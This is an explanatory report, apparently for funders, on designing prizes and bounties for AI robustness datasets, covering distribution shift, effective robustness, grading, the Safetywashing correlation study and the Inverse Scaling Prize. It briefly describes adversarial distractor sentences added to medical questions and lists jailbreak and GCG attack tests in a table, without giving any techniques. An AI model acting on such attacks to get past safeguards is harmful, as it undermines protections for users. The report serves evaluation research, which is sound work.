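# Designing Prizes and Bounties for AI Robustness Datasets and Benchmarks

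## What is a robustness dataset, and what can a funder pay for?

A robustness dataset is a set of test items, with correct answers, used to measure how well an AI model maintains its performance when its inputs are unusual, degraded or chosen to make it fail. Foundations, governments and companies fund these datasets through prizes, bounties, grants and contracts. The datasets are worth funding because a model can score well on a standard test and still have a weakness that appears when the questions change slightly.

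One example comes from MGSM, a public test of grade-school math word problems in several languages. *MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026) turned 248 MGSM questions into templates and gave each one five new sets of numbers without changing the logic. GPT-4.1, released by OpenAI in 2025, scored 96.4% on the original English questions and 81.5% on the renumbered ones. It missed 9 of the 248 originals and about 230 of the 1,240 new versions. At its original error rate, it would have missed about 45 of the new versions.

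Newer models lost less. GPT-5 fell from 96.8% to 92.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro from 98.0% to 94.4%. Xu and colleagues ran both at the lowest reasoning setting available, so these figures probably understate how well the models do in ordinary use. GPT-4.1 lost even more in Igbo than in English, falling from 79.0% to 58.5%. The scores alone do not show why any of this happens. The models may have seen the original questions in training, or the new numbers may make the sums harder.

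### Robust to what?

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adopts a common formal definition of robustness from an international technical standard. Robustness is a system's ability to maintain its level of performance when circumstances vary. The framework defines accuracy as closeness to the true values, and reliability as performing as required for a given time under given conditions. A model can be accurate and reliable on the inputs its builders expected and still lack robustness. NIST adds that a system should also keep potential harm to people low in unexpected settings. A set of questions and answers measures this only in part.

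The change in circumstances is usually called distribution shift, which means that the data a model is used on differ from the data it was built on. The shift is natural if it occurs in the world and synthetic if someone creates it by altering data. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) makes this distinction for models that name the object in a photograph. ObjectNet, a collection of unmodified photographs of objects in varied scenes, tests a natural shift away from ImageNet, the standard collection. ImageNet photographs with added blur or simulated fog test a synthetic one.

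Shifts in language data can also be natural or synthetic. OATML's *Introducing the Shifts Challenge* describes a natural one, from a 2021 competition in which a machine-learning group at Oxford and its partners trained translation systems on literary text and tested them on Reddit posts, with their slang and bad grammar. The new numbers in MGSM-Pro are synthetic, as are typing errors that a program adds to a question. Synthetic shifts are cheap to produce and exact, since anyone can add a known amount of fog to any photograph. Natural shifts have to be collected and labelled, and nobody can fully specify them in advance, but they are closer to the data a model will receive in use.

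An adversarial example is an input chosen deliberately to make a model fail. For images, Taori and colleagues used an algorithm that searches for tiny pixel changes, in one version no more than 2 steps on a scale of 255, that push a classifier towards a wrong label. For text, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models*, had GPT-4o write an irrelevant sentence using a term from a wrong answer option, then added it to a medical exam question. If "cancer" was a wrong option, the added sentence might be "The patient's zodiac sign is Cancer." All 28 models they tested lost accuracy on the neurosurgery questions, the proprietary ones by 1.4% to 6.7% and the open ones by up to 20.4%. This attack is milder than the pixel search because nobody tuned the sentences against a particular model.

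How much a model's performance drops depends heavily on how the input is changed. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that alterations within a single medical question had a modest effect, but Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 91.2% to 13.5% when misleading material, in the style of a retrieved document, arrived in a later turn of the conversation. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) reports that small open models lost 6.8 percentage points on average when false content entered the prompt, and 1.8 points when the wording moved between professional and lay medical terms. These are older or smaller models, and today's best may do better on both kinds of test. The gap between types of change is more useful to a funder than the scores themselves, because it shows that an offer to fund "a robustness dataset"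 needs to specify the type of change.

### From one test item to a benchmark

Here is an invented question of the MGSM type: a baker fills 18 boxes with 12 rolls each and sells 150 rolls; how many are left? The question is the input, and 66 is the correct answer. A template like those in MGSM-Pro stores the calculation as a formula, boxes times rolls per box minus sales, with limits on the numbers so that the baker never sells more than she has. With 23 boxes, 14 rolls per box and 187 sales, the formula gives 135, so nobody has to work out the new answer by hand. Xu and colleagues also made versions with an irrelevant sentence, which here might mention how many boxes the baker's neighbour filled. GPT-5's English score fell to 88.0% when the questions had both new numbers and an irrelevant sentence.

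If a question rests on an impossible premise, the correct answer is to say so rather than give a number. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) found that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, solved all 213 problems of an ordinary type in all five runs, but offered a solution to 29% of the nonsensical ones.

A grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, then marks the response right or wrong. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered 100 grade-school problems in seven ways, including typing errors, changes of layout, irrelevant context and conflicting instructions. For questions that still had an answer, a program accepted any number within 0.1% of the known one. For questions made unanswerable, a language model scored the response on a four-point scale, from zero for a confident answer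 to one for openly rejecting the question.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the weaknesses of three kinds of grader. Code is fast and cheap but rejects valid answers in an unexpected form. Model graders can handle free text but need checking against people. Human experts judge best but are slow and expensive. A grader that looks only at the final answer also misses bad reasoning. In one item from *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025), the prompt claimed that other physicians had ruled out the drug bromocriptine, which was the correct choice. The model still chose it but gave an erroneous rationale.

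The metric is the rule that combines the marks on individual items into one figure. The simplest is accuracy, the share of items answered correctly. A natural measure of robustness is the drop in accuracy between the ordinary items and the altered ones. GPT-4.1 falls from 96.4% to 81.5%, a loss of 14.9 points, while GPT-5 loses 4.0. Golsefid adds a "collapse point", the mildest level of alteration at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its score on the unaltered problems. Both calculations need results on ordinary and altered items, so a robustness dataset usually includes both or relies on an existing test for the ordinary ones.

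The last part is the harness, the software that gives the model the items, tools and limits and collects its answers. Its settings can change a score. The MGSM-Pro harness prompted models to reason step by step in English and finish with a bare number, and cut off answers at 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A model whose answer ran past the limit could fail a problem it was able to solve. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a coding test, in which a task can ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the grader looks in one particular place. An agent that saves the script elsewhere can then fail despite following the instructions.

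A dataset becomes a benchmark when it has a metric, a grader and rules for running the test, so that two people independently testing the same model should get about the same result. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares benchmarking to a school exam, in which everyone gets the same questions and the marking criteria are set beforehand. Some people call a single benchmark an "evaluation". *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and blocs, notes this confusion in its glossary. The guidance covers choosing and running existing tests but not building new ones. The draft guidance in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* likewise covers the steps from selecting benchmarks to reporting results, so both documents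 are less useful for funding a new test than for running an existing one.

### Three things called an AI prize

Organisers use "prize" to describe paying for three different things. Some pay people to build a test. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* lists one example, SafeBench, a $250,000 competition for new benchmarks. Some pay people to do well on a test, as the K Prize does for AI systems that fix real software bugs. Others pay people to find failures in a model, hoping to turn those failures into test items.

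This report is about paying people to build the test. It also covers prizes for high scores and payments for finding failures where they are relevant, which is often. A prize for high scores is only as good as the test behind it, and it gives entrants a reason to exploit every flaw in that test. Failure-finding provides raw material for the test. CSET describes red-teaming, its best-known form, as asking testers to get past a model's safeguards or make it behave in unexpected ways. To turn a failure into a test item, somebody has to record the input, settle the correct answer and decide how to grade it. Anthropic recommends that developers do this with the failures their users report, and suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures.

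These categories overlap in practice. For Humanity's Last Exam, the Center for AI Safety asked the public for questions that would stump current AI systems, so contributors built the test by looking for failures.

### Who gets paid when, and who carries the risk

A funder promises a prize in advance and pays it after the work to the entries judged best, so entrants risk both failing and being beaten. A funder pays a bounty for each completed piece of work that meets stated conditions, so the worker risks missing the conditions but not losing to a better rival. A funder pays a grant before or during the work, based on a proposal, so the funder bears most of the loss if the project fails. Under a contract, a funder pays for an agreed piece of work, and the two sides negotiate the payment schedule and how to divide the risk.

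Prize entrants face a large risk of winning nothing. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, SafeBench drew nearly a hundred submissions and had eight winners, so more than nine in ten received no award. Entrants also depend on the judges. Under the Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms* for a question-writing contest with a prize pool from the data company Scale AI, the organisers judged the questions, their decisions were final, and entrants won only if their questions were chosen for awards.

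When funders commission work, they sponsor a named team. The Pentagon's office for operational testing did this with a team led from Virginia Tech, whose work appears in Freeman, Adams and colleagues (2024), *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness*. The researchers did not have to finish a harness first and hope that it beat someone else's. Under any of the four arrangements, the funder still risks getting work that meets the agreed terms but measures nothing useful.

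### Why pay at all?

A good dataset is expensive to make and costs almost nothing to copy. One laboratory can use it without depriving another, and a builder who publishes it cannot easily charge the people who benefit. Economists call such things public goods and expect private buyers to pay for too few of them. Governments have long filled part of the gap for AI. NIST dates its work in the area to the late 1960s, when it began measuring automated fingerprint identification. *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, from PYMNTS, reports a new programme that tests models on unseen data. But NIST also says that it cannot address every application and setting and aims for those where the need for measurement is greatest, which leaves room for other funders.

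Some of what a funder pays for would have appeared anyway, because companies already build tests for their own products and academics publish datasets for the credit. The share that would not have appeared without the money is its additionality, and the public-goods argument is not enough to estimate it. The case for funding looks strongest for tests that a company would rather keep private, or that no company has much reason to make.

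Another motive for funders is to influence what researchers work on. OATML says people often credit major advances to "goalposts" such as ImageNet in computer vision, the GLUE tasks in language and a suite of Atari games in reinforcement learning. In 2021 it saw little of the kind for robustness, where most tests were small or relied on synthetic changes. OATML was launching its own benchmark, and its view rests more on reputation than on any measured effect. Still, researchers need some way to show progress, and a convenient public test provides one.

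A poor test can influence developers just as strongly. CSET warns of "teaching to the test", in which developers optimise for a high result at the expense of other goals. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science sees a related danger in automatic grading, which favours what a machine can score easily over what the evaluator wanted to know. Rankings can also depend on design choices that few readers would notice. When Xu and colleagues averaged results over at least five altered versions of each problem, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from third place to seventh.

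## What makes a robustness dataset informative?

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 finished about one question apart on the 248 original MGSM problems, but 11.3 points apart on the renumbered versions. The renumbered versions revealed a difference between the models that the originals did not, but it may not be a difference in robustness. GPT-5 is the stronger model in general, and both models scored so high on the originals that a stronger model could not have led by much. The renumbered problems may just have been hard enough to show GPT-5's general advantage.

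Models that do better on ordinary data usually also do better on shifted data, so a high score under shift may only mean that the model is good at the task. A funder can then end up paying for another measure of general capability.

### Separating robustness from accuracy

One way to allow for this is to measure how much accuracy a model loses under a shift. Taori and colleagues compare a model that falls from 80% to 75% with one that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate under the shift, but they call the first more robust because it loses 5 points rather than 14. The drop is still an imperfect measure because its usual size varies with the model's accuracy before the shift.

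Effective robustness corrects for this by comparing a model with others of similar ordinary accuracy:

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − accuracy predicted from ordinary accuracy

The prediction comes from a line fitted across many models. Taori and colleagues used 78 standard image models, none built to be especially robust. They fitted the line to log-odds (the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) because a straight line through raw percentages can predict scores above 100%.

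Suppose a funder has results for 40 models on an ordinary maths test and a renumbered version, and the fitted line is: shifted log-odds = 0.94 × ordinary log-odds − 0.55. A new model gets 80% on the ordinary test, which is odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of 1.386. The line predicts shifted log-odds of 0.94 × 1.386 − 0.55, or about 0.753, which means odds of 2.12 to 1 and an accuracy of 68%. The model actually scores 71% on the renumbered test, so its effective robustness is 3 points.

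A second model gets 90% on the ordinary test and 82% on the renumbered one. It scores higher under shift than the first model and drops less, by 8 points instead of 9. But the line predicts 82% for any model that gets 90% on the ordinary test, so the second model's effective robustness is zero.

Three points is also a small amount to measure. With 250 test items, a score of 71% has a margin of error of about 5.6 points either way. With 1,240 items it is 2.5 points, though the margin is wider if many items come from the same template. The fitted line adds more uncertainty. If a model has memorised some of the ordinary items, the prediction will be too high and the model will look less robust than it is.

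A technique can raise a model's effective robustness while lowering its accuracy under the shift. Taori and colleagues tested image models on neighbouring video frames, where the picture barely changes but a model's answer sometimes does. On one of these tests, models trained to resist pixel attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Yet for ResNet-50, a common model design, the training lowered accuracy under the shift by an average of 8.5 points. The models had moved above the line by losing ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also report "relative robustness", the change in shifted accuracy that a technique produces in the model it is applied to, and they want both measures to be positive.

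### What the image studies found

In 2020, Taori and colleagues used these measures to check whether robustness research was working. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 86 built or trained specifically for robustness and another 30 trained on much more data than usual. The conditions included seven natural shifts, one of which was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as possible.

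Robustness to synthetic shifts was a poor guide to robustness to natural ones. Among the non-standard models, the correlation between accuracy on digitally altered photographs and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For pixel attacks it was −0.05. These figures average over many kinds of alteration, and robustness to some individual ones, such as blur or changed brightness, tracked particular natural shifts better. But training a model on blurred or brightened photographs still gave it little effective robustness on new collections of photographs. A funder who buys a cheap synthetic dataset to improve real-world performance should therefore ask for evidence linking its alterations to the natural problem.

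Training on larger and more diverse data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case that Taori and colleagues describe for ImageNetV2, a model trained with 300 million additional images lost 7.5 points where the line predicted 8.6. Another model trained on the same images did no better than predicted. Quantity alone does not seem to explain the benefit, since cutting ImageNet to as little as a thirty-second of its size made models less accurate but left their effective robustness unchanged.

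*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) then measured how closely models follow the line, using more than 100,000 test runs of over 3,000 trained models, from old statistical methods to the neural networks of the day. Across 219 models, ordinary accuracy accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2. The figure was 98.4% for satellite photographs from later years, scored on the worst-performing region of the world. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but rarely off it.

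Someone who already knew the models' ordinary scores would therefore have learned almost nothing new about their ranking from a test like ImageNetV2. The test was still useful once, because it showed that every standard model lost accuracy on photographs collected in nearly the same way as the originals.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, which are more encouraging for a funder. In Camelyon17, a model decides whether a patch of breast tissue contains a tumour, and the shifted images come from a hospital that contributed no training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. The spread remained when the researchers averaged each model over ten training runs, so random variation in training doesn't fully explain it. A hospital choosing between two of these models would have needed the shifted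 test, because their scores on the training hospitals were the same.

Camelyon17 is one of ten datasets in *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020). Earlier benchmarks often created distribution shifts by hand, for instance by recolouring handwritten digits or training on cartoons and testing on photographs. Koh and colleagues instead worked with specialists who had already encountered shifts in their own fields. The datasets include images from wildlife cameras in new places, reviews by new customers and code from new projects. In the satellite data, a model classified land use correctly in 55.3% of images from the Americas but 32.8% of those from Africa.

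WILDS included a dataset only if the shift substantially reduced accuracy, the shift reflected a real use, and the training data contained enough information for better methods to be able to improve accuracy. The first condition ruled out several realistic candidates, such as reviews from new Yelp users and driving scenes from new locations, where accuracy did not drop appreciably. A shift can be real and common without reducing accuracy much, so each candidate has to be tested.

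### Does the line describe the models or the tests?

Newer work suggests that accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data are closely related in large part because of how people built the tests. The argument depends on models learning shortcuts. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, a model trained on photographs of cows mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand learns to label any animal on grass a cow. This shortcut raises accuracy on ordinary photographs but lowers it on photographs of camels on grass.

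On many popular benchmarks, models with high ordinary accuracy also do well under shift, though some should do badly if shortcuts of this kind were doing damage. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that this is because the benchmarks lack shifts that make the shortcuts harmful. In the cow example, such a benchmark would use new test photographs but still show the cows on grass.

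Pooling different items can hide the same problem. Imagine 1,000 shifted items, 100 of which have a misleading background. A newer model improves from 70% to 80% on the other 900 but falls from 50% to 30% on those 100. Its overall score still rises from 68% to 75%, so the average hides the failure. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding groups of related items on which the usual relation breaks down, and reports such groups in widely used benchmarks. A search through enough items will turn up some odd groups by chance, so a builder who uses such a method should confirm the result on models not used in the search.

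Models with better ordinary accuracy can even do worse under shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that errors in the training data, combined with irrelevant features that a model can learn to use, are enough to cause this. They prove a version of this result for simple linear models.

If a shift makes everything somewhat harder, a funder should still start by expecting a linear relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under the shift. A dataset that targets a particular shortcut is more likely to produce results that ordinary accuracy does not predict.

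### Language models and agents

Effective robustness is harder to calculate for today's language models. Researchers could fit the line to image models that were all trained on the same dataset. Language models are trained on different and mostly undisclosed data, so it is often unclear which data are "ordinary" for a given model. A builder can still fit a line across many models using an unaltered test, but the result will depend more on the choice of test and models.

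Recent evidence suggests that ordinary scores leave out a good deal. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) concludes that language models cope fairly well with mild shifts but can fail abruptly with an unfamiliar language or highly specialised jargon. GPT-4.1's large loss on renumbered questions in Igbo fits that pattern. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) cites evidence that smaller models tuned for one field beat general language models on familiar data but lost that advantage on unfamiliar data.

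When scores fall on a natural shift, the new items may simply be harder. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) tests for this using 192 pairs of datasets made from real user prompts, each with a familiar and a shifted half. It compares 81 models tuned on the familiar prompts with models tuned on the shifted ones. If a model tuned on the shifted prompts also does badly on them, the prompts are hard. If it does well, unfamiliarity is the likelier cause of the drop. Training the comparison models is expensive, but a dataset builder could use the method on a sample of the items.

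Agents, models that take actions with software tools over many steps, can fail in more ways. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. The tests made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, changed the format of the data and tool interfaces, or used GPT-4o to reword the instructions without changing their meaning. The robustness score is accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before it, capped at 1, so an agent that goes from 90% to 81% scores 0.9.

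Most models scored close to the maximum on tool failures and format changes. Reworded instructions separated the models much better, and the newest ones showed only modest improvement. This is slightly surprising, since a broken tool seems like a bigger problem than rewording. Rabanser and colleagues note that they tested only some of the changes an agent could encounter, so the near-perfect scores may reflect the mildness of the changes as much as the robustness of the models.

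More broadly, they found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose quickly. Their reliability measure combines robustness with how consistently an agent behaves and how well it can judge its own success, so this result is not about robustness alone. The customer-service test was also small. Only 26 of its 50 tasks remained after excluding 24 in which other researchers had found errors, so a single task changes the score by almost 4 percentage points.

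Agents also give different results when they repeat the same task. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for every model they tested. A robustness dataset for agents therefore needs repeated runs on both the unaltered and altered tasks. Otherwise, a builder can mistake this variation for an effect of the change.

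### How far do safety tests measure capability?

People often present robustness datasets as safety tests, and safety tests have the same difficulty with general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured the size of this difficulty in *Safetywashing*. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on capability tests covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of those scores that best spread the models apart. This combination captured about 71% of the variation across the tests, and they used it as each model's capability score. Finally, they calculated how well the models' ranking by capability agreed with their ranking on each safety test.

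Around half of the safety tests had a high correlation with capability. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues treat anything under 40% as low. TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common misconceptions, reached 81.2%. A test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer, came out at −66.8%, so the more capable models did worse. The results for adversarial tests varied widely:

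| Test in Ren and colleagues | What it contains | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Reasoning questions written to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with typing errors, reworded text and added sentences | 65.5% |
| The same kind of GLUE tasks, unaltered | Ordinary language tasks | 61.7% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Language tasks with stronger word changes | 45.8% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards | −31.4% |
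| GCG | Text that a program optimises to get past safeguards | −28.4% |

For someone funding a robustness dataset, the most useful comparison is between AdvGLUE and the unaltered GLUE tasks. The correlation was about the same for both, so altering the tasks added little for ranking these models. Nobody could have seen this without results on the unaltered tasks. AdvGLUE++, which uses stronger word changes, had a lower correlation, though still not one that Ren and colleagues would call low.

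The jailbreak tests gave a different result, perhaps because resisting them depends more on how a developer trains a model to refuse requests than on the model's general skill. The negative correlations are uncertain because, with only 26 models, a correlation needs to reach roughly 39% in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Some of these results are therefore compatible with no relation. The models are also old (Llama 3 70B was among the strongest), so the correlations could be different for current systems.

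The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of questions. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. The Brier score, a common way to test this, averages the squared gap between a model's confidence and the actual result. Part of the score measures calibration, and another part improves as the model becomes more accurate. Ren and colleagues found that, across language models answering the same general-knowledge questions, accuracy had a 95.5% correlation with the Brier score and a 20.1% correlation with calibration error alone. Rabanser and colleagues use a Brier score for the predictability part of their reliability figure, so that part probably rises with accuracy too, although they describe their metrics as independent of accuracy.

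The main objections came in comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post in which adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) summarised the work. One commenter, shash42, pointed out that the correlations describe how AI development has gone so far and may reveal little about the tests themselves. Newer models tend to be more capable and may also have had more safety work, so capability and safety could rise together without one causing the other. A benchmark builder could also lower the correlation by choosing models that had received extra safety training. adamk agreed that the correlations do not show causation and can change with the set of models, but defended them as a practical first step towards finding out which problems will persist as models improve.

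Another commenter, nostalgebraist, asked what the paper meant by "slope", which it doesn't define, and suggested reporting either the correlation together with how much scores vary across models, or only the slope, meaning how much a score rises as capability increases. If scores rise only from 50% to 52% as models improve, the models' ranking may match capability perfectly, but no company could present that two-point gain as a safety breakthrough. adamk agreed that variation across models was a more natural way to describe the point. Both comments are good reasons to publish the individual scores along with any correlation.

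### When a test that follows capability is still worth having

Rejecting every dataset on which scores correlate with capability would be a mistake. If a shift lowers every model's accuracy by exactly 20 points, ordinary and shifted accuracy correlate perfectly, and every model has zero effective robustness. But a hospital that expects 90% accuracy still needs to know that it will get 70%. It cares about how accurate the model is for its patients, whether that accuracy comes from robustness or general capability.

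The summary by adamk and colleagues allows for this. It applies the criticism only to "hill-climbing" benchmarks, which researchers try to improve on, and not to "diagnostic" ones, which show whether a model has reached some threshold. A high correlation can also help a funder decide where to spend money. If a weakness shrinks as models improve, developers will probably fix it without help, and the funder can support something else.

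A low correlation with capability does not show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A test that gave out random marks would also have no correlation with capability.

The right test to fund depends on how the funder will use the result. Accuracy under a realistic shift is the right measure for deciding whether a system is ready for use, and it doesn't matter if that accuracy correlates with capability. A funder who wants to draw researchers to neglected problems has more reason to insist on a score that general progress in AI will not raise by itself. Most prizes for robustness datasets have this second aim, which is why SafeBench asked entrants to separate safety from capability.

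### What to look for in a dataset

An informative dataset starts from a specific failure, in a use that exists or is likely to exist soon. This is less common than it sounds. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only predefined, known risks, usually with fixed prompts. Only five fell into the group that includes distribution shift, a problem that machine-learning researchers know well but rarely build into safety tests.

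It also helps to know how often the failure would come up. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on a type of request by how common that type is in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. By their estimate, it would comply with about 1 self-harm request and 7 hateful or toxic ones in every 100,000 queries of all kinds. The expected number of failures differs about sixfold, even though the refusal rates are less than 3 points apart.

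A robustness dataset needs a control set of unshifted items that match the shifted ones in everything but the shift. This is easy for synthetic shifts, since the original item is the control, but takes more work for natural ones. When Taori and colleagues tested models on a collection that covered only some of ImageNet's categories, they calculated ordinary accuracy on the same categories. They also chose natural test sets whose labels people had thoroughly reviewed, and cited evidence that humans do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Without such checks, a drop in a model's score could come from wrong labels or from photographs that nobody could identify.

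An informative dataset must also leave models room to improve. The tool failures in Rabanser and colleagues' test were too easy to separate most models, and a dataset so hard that every model scores near zero can't separate them either. Koh and colleagues were right to require some prospect of a solution, because a shift that no method could handle gives researchers nothing to work on. Difficulty for one model is weak evidence that a dataset will stay hard. ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs that one model got wrong, became much easier for later models.

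Finally, the score should provide information that ordinary accuracy does not. A builder can check this before anyone pays for the full dataset by running a pilot version on a varied group of models, plotting shifted accuracy against accuracy on the control set, and measuring how far the models lie from the line. If the distances are within the margin of error, the dataset probably will not show which models are more robust, and the builder should try a sharper change or look for a group of items with a different pattern of results. If two models with the same ordinary score differ by 20 points on the shifted set, as some did on Camelyon17, the dataset measures something that the ordinary test does not.

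## What did earlier prizes for datasets and benchmarks produce?

In 2022 a group of researchers, most of them at New York University or the non-profit FAR AI, offered $250,000 for datasets on which models score worse as they become more capable. Such datasets measure something that ordinary accuracy does not. The contest, called the Inverse Scaling Prize, drew 99 entries and paid for eleven datasets, which anyone can now use.

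Language models usually improve predictably as their builders add parameters, training text and computing power. Inverse scaling means that performance on a task gets worse instead. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), an account of the contest, explains why this might happen. Training rewards a model for predicting human text, including its clichés, mistakes and misinformation. A model that predicts text better can therefore do worse on a task where the most likely next word is the wrong answer.

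### How the Inverse Scaling Prize worked

In NYU's call for entries, *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize*, the organisers asked for "an important task where larger language models do worse". They offered one grand prize of $100,000, up to five second prizes of $20,000 and up to ten third prizes of $5,000. How much of this money they paid ended up depending on the requirement that the task be important.

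Each entry was a dataset of at least 300 examples, though the organisers recommended about 1,000. They based these numbers on how many examples from an existing language test it took to see a clear trend across GPT-3 models of different sizes. In ten of the eleven winning datasets, each example was a prompt with a fixed set of possible answers. The harness read the probability the model gave to each answer, without having the model write anything, and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. If a model gave the right answer a probability of 2% and the wrong one 6%, these became 25% and 75%, and the model got the item wrong. This grading is exact and takes few resources, but it forces a choice on a model that might otherwise have asked what the question meant.

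Entrants also had to explain why the task mattered, why they expected inverse scaling, how they had made the data and what a human checker would need to know. They had to include a plot of results from testing GPT-3 models. The organisers provided a notebook that ran these tests in a web browser, and gave OpenAI credits to everyone who applied for them. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, offered $500 of labelling to the first ten entrants who asked. This support made entering much cheaper, which matters when most entrants will win nothing.

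The contest had two rounds. After the first, entrants received reviewers' comments, results from testing their datasets on more models, and an early decision on prizes. They could then revise their datasets and enter again. The first round had 50 entries and four winners, and the second had 49 entries and seven winners. Some second-round entries were revisions, so the 99 entries contained a little over 80 different ideas.

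Two first-round winners used the second round to broaden their datasets, which a single deadline would not have allowed. One dataset tested whether models could repeat famous quotations with a changed ending. Its builders added sentences with spelling and grammar mistakes, which showed that the problem was not limited to quotations. The other gave familiar mathematical symbols new meanings, and its builder extended this to ordinary words.

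### How the organisers checked the entries

Entrants could test their examples on GPT-3 before submitting them, so they could have kept only the ones that produced the desired trend. To catch this, the organisers ran every dataset on models that entrants had no access to, including some from Anthropic and two families from DeepMind, Gopher and Chinchilla. The check was slightly weaker for entries revised between rounds, because the entrants had already seen results from these private models. One set of scores is hard to exploit, but a funder who wants a clean check in the second round should reserve some models for it.

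The organisers also needed to know that the official answers were right. As McKenzie and colleagues point out, anyone could produce inverse scaling by switching the labels on simple true-or-false questions, which would make better models look worse. Surge AI's workers, who were allowed to look things up online, answered a random sample of at least 50 examples from each winning dataset and agreed with 98% to 100% of the official answers.

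A sample of 50 is enough to catch a badly labelled dataset but not a slightly faulty one. Even if workers agree with all 50 answers, up to 6% of the answers in the full dataset could still be disputable. Checking answers also does little to detect other faults. After writing their paper, McKenzie and colleagues found grammatical errors in just under a tenth of the examples in one winning dataset, although removing those examples barely changed the results.

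The judges worked from a rubric with six criteria:

| Criterion | To be accepted | To win the grand prize |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Scores fall fairly steadily as models grow | Scores fall clearly at every step |
| Generality | The trend appears on some public and some private models | It appears on every model tested |
| Importance | A fairly convincing case that the failure would harm someone or sheds light on where models fail | A very convincing case that it affects how developers must build or release models |
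| Novelty and surprise | New and somewhat surprising | New, surprising and instructive about language models |
| Coverage | Examples include different types and wordings of the task | They include almost all the important ones |
| Reproducibility | A dataset rebuilt from the description shows the trend, perhaps more weakly | The rebuilt dataset shows it as strongly or more so |

To win a third prize, an entry had to meet every condition in the middle column. A second prize also required meeting some of the conditions in the right-hand column.

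Reproducibility is the criterion most worth copying. An entrant can secretly discard every example that spoils the trend, and checking the answers to the remaining examples may not reveal this, since they may all be correct. But if someone else makes new examples from the written description, the trend should disappear. The reviewers' score sheet had marks from 1 to 5 for strength, danger, insight into model failures, novelty, surprise and coverage, but none for reproducibility or generality. The organisers presumably judged those two themselves, since they had the private models.

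They awarded eleven third prizes, one more than planned, and no second or grand prize. The awards totaled $55,000, or 22% of the money on offer. McKenzie and colleagues explain that no entry met the criteria for a higher prize and that many, in particular, did not sufficiently demonstrate real-world consequences.

The tiered prizes let the funder keep $195,000 rather than spend it on work that fell short. Entrants received an average of about $556 per entry, less than the headline prize money suggested. The contest's required format also made the importance criterion hard to meet. A few hundred short prompts can show that a model makes a mistake, but showing that the mistake would hurt somebody requires evidence about how people use the model. A funder who wants that evidence should ask for it in the call for entries and allow time to collect it.

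### Two of the winning tasks

Hindsight Neglect, by an anonymous entrant, contains 315 questions about whether someone was right to take a bet. In one, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He plays and wins $5. He still made a bad decision, because the bet loses $46.70 on average.

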